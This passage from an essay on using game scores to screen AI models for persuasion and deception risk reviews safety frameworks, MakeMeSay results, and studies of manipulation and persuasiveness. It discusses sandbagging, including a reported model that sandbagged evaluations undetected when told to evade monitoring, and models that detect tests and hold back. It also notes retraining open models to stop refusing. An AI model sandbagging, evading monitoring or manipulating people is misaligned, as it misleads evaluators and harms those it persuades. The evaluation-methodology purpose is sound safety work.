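Several organisations also treat persuasion and deception as separate risks. Google's framework puts manipulation under misuse by people and has a separate level for *stealth*, a model's ability to get around basic oversight. The xAI system card reports tests of manipulation as a dangerous ability and of lying as a sign that people could lose control of the model. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation separately from strategic deception. A single social score that combines bluffing, cooperation and deception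 doesn't fit any of these categories.

The frameworks also set rules for the quality of evidence. Framework text from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, requires the best available methods for bringing out a model's abilities, so that developers don't underestimate them. It also requires results that others can reproduce and that hold outside the test. METR notes that a later version draws on California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Google similarly tries to give models enough computing time and suitable tools when testing them.

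At least one company, xAI, has nevertheless used a game as its main evidence. In MakeMeSay, a model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret codeword without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini. xAI considers the game particularly simple and concludes from the poor result that the model's persuasive abilities don't pose a significant risk.

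The argument assumes that a model that could manipulate people would also win this game, which is doubtful. Winning requires steering a conversation towards one word without giving it away, while the models in the opinion experiments succeeded by supplying many facts. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models used across those experiments. Their headline results pool the models, so they don't show how persuasive Grok 4.20 is by itself, but they are a good reason not to rely on its 8%.

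### When a high score is a false alarm

Ordinary progress in language models can raise a bluffing score without any change in deceptive skill, since even abilities that help with mathematics can help a model win games. An evaluator might reply that stronger models are more dangerous anyway, so the score would still identify the dangerous ones. Some evidence supports this. *CogManip* (2026) had an AI judge rate the manipulative behaviour of 13 models in 1,000 scenarios. Four models stood out as especially manipulative, and all four were among the five with the highest ratings on a general leaderboard.

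The exception was GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest general rating but wasn't in the manipulative group. *CogManip* suggests that training may have made the model less manipulative than its ability would predict. A bluffing score that mostly reflected general strength would have wrongly indicated that GPT-5.4 behaves manipulatively, though it might have been right about what the model could do under other instructions.

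A model's general strength is also an imperfect guide to how well it persuades people. In the *Science* experiments, a tenfold increase in computing power for training was associated with a gain of 1.8 points in persuasion among models given the same post-training. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Computing power isn't the same as strength in games, but the result shows that a model that is better overall isn't always more persuasive.

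A high bluffing score is a reason to test the model on people. The score would be better evidence of danger if the model bluffed much better than others with the same overall rating, and did so in conversation as well as in card games.

### When a low score is false reassurance

For safety, mistaking a dangerous model for a harmless one is usually worse than the reverse. A model with a low score may still be able to bluff, like the player with three losses in the DINA example.

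Open refusal is the easiest cause to notice, and a prompt that presents bluffing as part of the game often prevents it. A criminal could also retrain an openly available model until it no longer refuses.

Poor prompting is harder to detect, because the output still looks like a real attempt. In the *Science* experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some prompts based on well-known persuasion theories did worse than that plain instruction. Training can make an even bigger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues built a program that predicted which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model's effect rose from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.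 An evaluator who had tested only the original model would have underestimated how persuasive someone with modest resources could make it.

A model may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could sandbag evaluations without being detected. Researchers had instructed it to evade monitoring, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted.

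A model that tends to avoid deceiving others might play below its ability without being instructed to. It could make weak arguments and legal but overly cautious bets, and its logs would look like those of a poor player.

A model that detects when it is being tested can hold back more easily, and Astra often detects tests. The news outlet Transformer reports that the evaluator Apollo Research thought this limited what its tests could show.

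An evaluator could check whether a model is holding back by running the same bluffing game under two descriptions, one presenting it as a test for dangerous deception and the other as an ordinary strategy contest. If the model plays much better in the contest, the lower score is not a fair measure of its ability. The gap could also come from the wording, and using several versions of each description would reduce that problem. Equal scores are less informative because the model may hold back under both descriptions.

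### Game scores as a cheap first test

Despite these problems, game scores could help researchers decide which models to test on people first. Researchers can run games at any time without human participants, and can compare every new version of a model with the last one. The games are also safe, since nobody loses real money or comes away with a false belief.

Screening with games saves little money when only one model needs testing, however. Participants in the comparison with human experts earned about £12 an hour, so a thousand participants would cost around £4,000 if each session took 20 minutes. Groups of about that size gave a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. A company about to release a leading model can easily afford such a test and has no good excuse for relying on games alone. Screening makes more sense for the many versions a company produces during training, or for an outside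 group that wants to follow hundreds of open models.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerously good at deceiving people. A game test flags nine of these ten, and also 27 of the 90 harmless ones. The evaluator then has to test only 36 models on people and misses one dangerous model. About 1.6% of the 64 unflagged models are dangerous, compared with 10% of the original 100.

If half of the dangerous models hold back or refuse to bluff in the game, the test misses 5.5 of the ten on average, and 8% of the unflagged models are dangerous. A low score then barely changes the evaluator's estimate, even though the test works as well as before on models that try. The value of screening therefore depends mostly on whether dangerous models play as well as they can.

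Google's framework allows lighter versions of its tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that an updated model is still below a threshold. Games are poorly suited to this use because it relies on low scores, which are the least trustworthy game results. It is sensible to run a full test when a bluffing score rises sharply between two versions, but the absence of a rise is a poor reason to skip one.

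An evaluator can estimate how many dangerous models the games miss by also testing a random sample of the unflagged models on people. If none of 30 turns out to be dangerous, the true share among unflagged models is probably below 10%. That wouldn't distinguish the good screening test from the bad one in the example above, because both 1.6% and 8% are below 10%. Ruling out 8% would take at least 36 models, none of them dangerous. The evaluator should repeat this check with new models as training methods change.

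Evaluators should also check whether the bluffing score works better for screening than the overall rating. In the *CogManip* results, a cut-off on the general leaderboard would have flagged the four most manipulative models and only one other, without using any bluffing tags. If the overall rating identifies the models best at deceiving people as reliably as the bluffing score does, evaluators should screen with that rating and drop the bluffing score.
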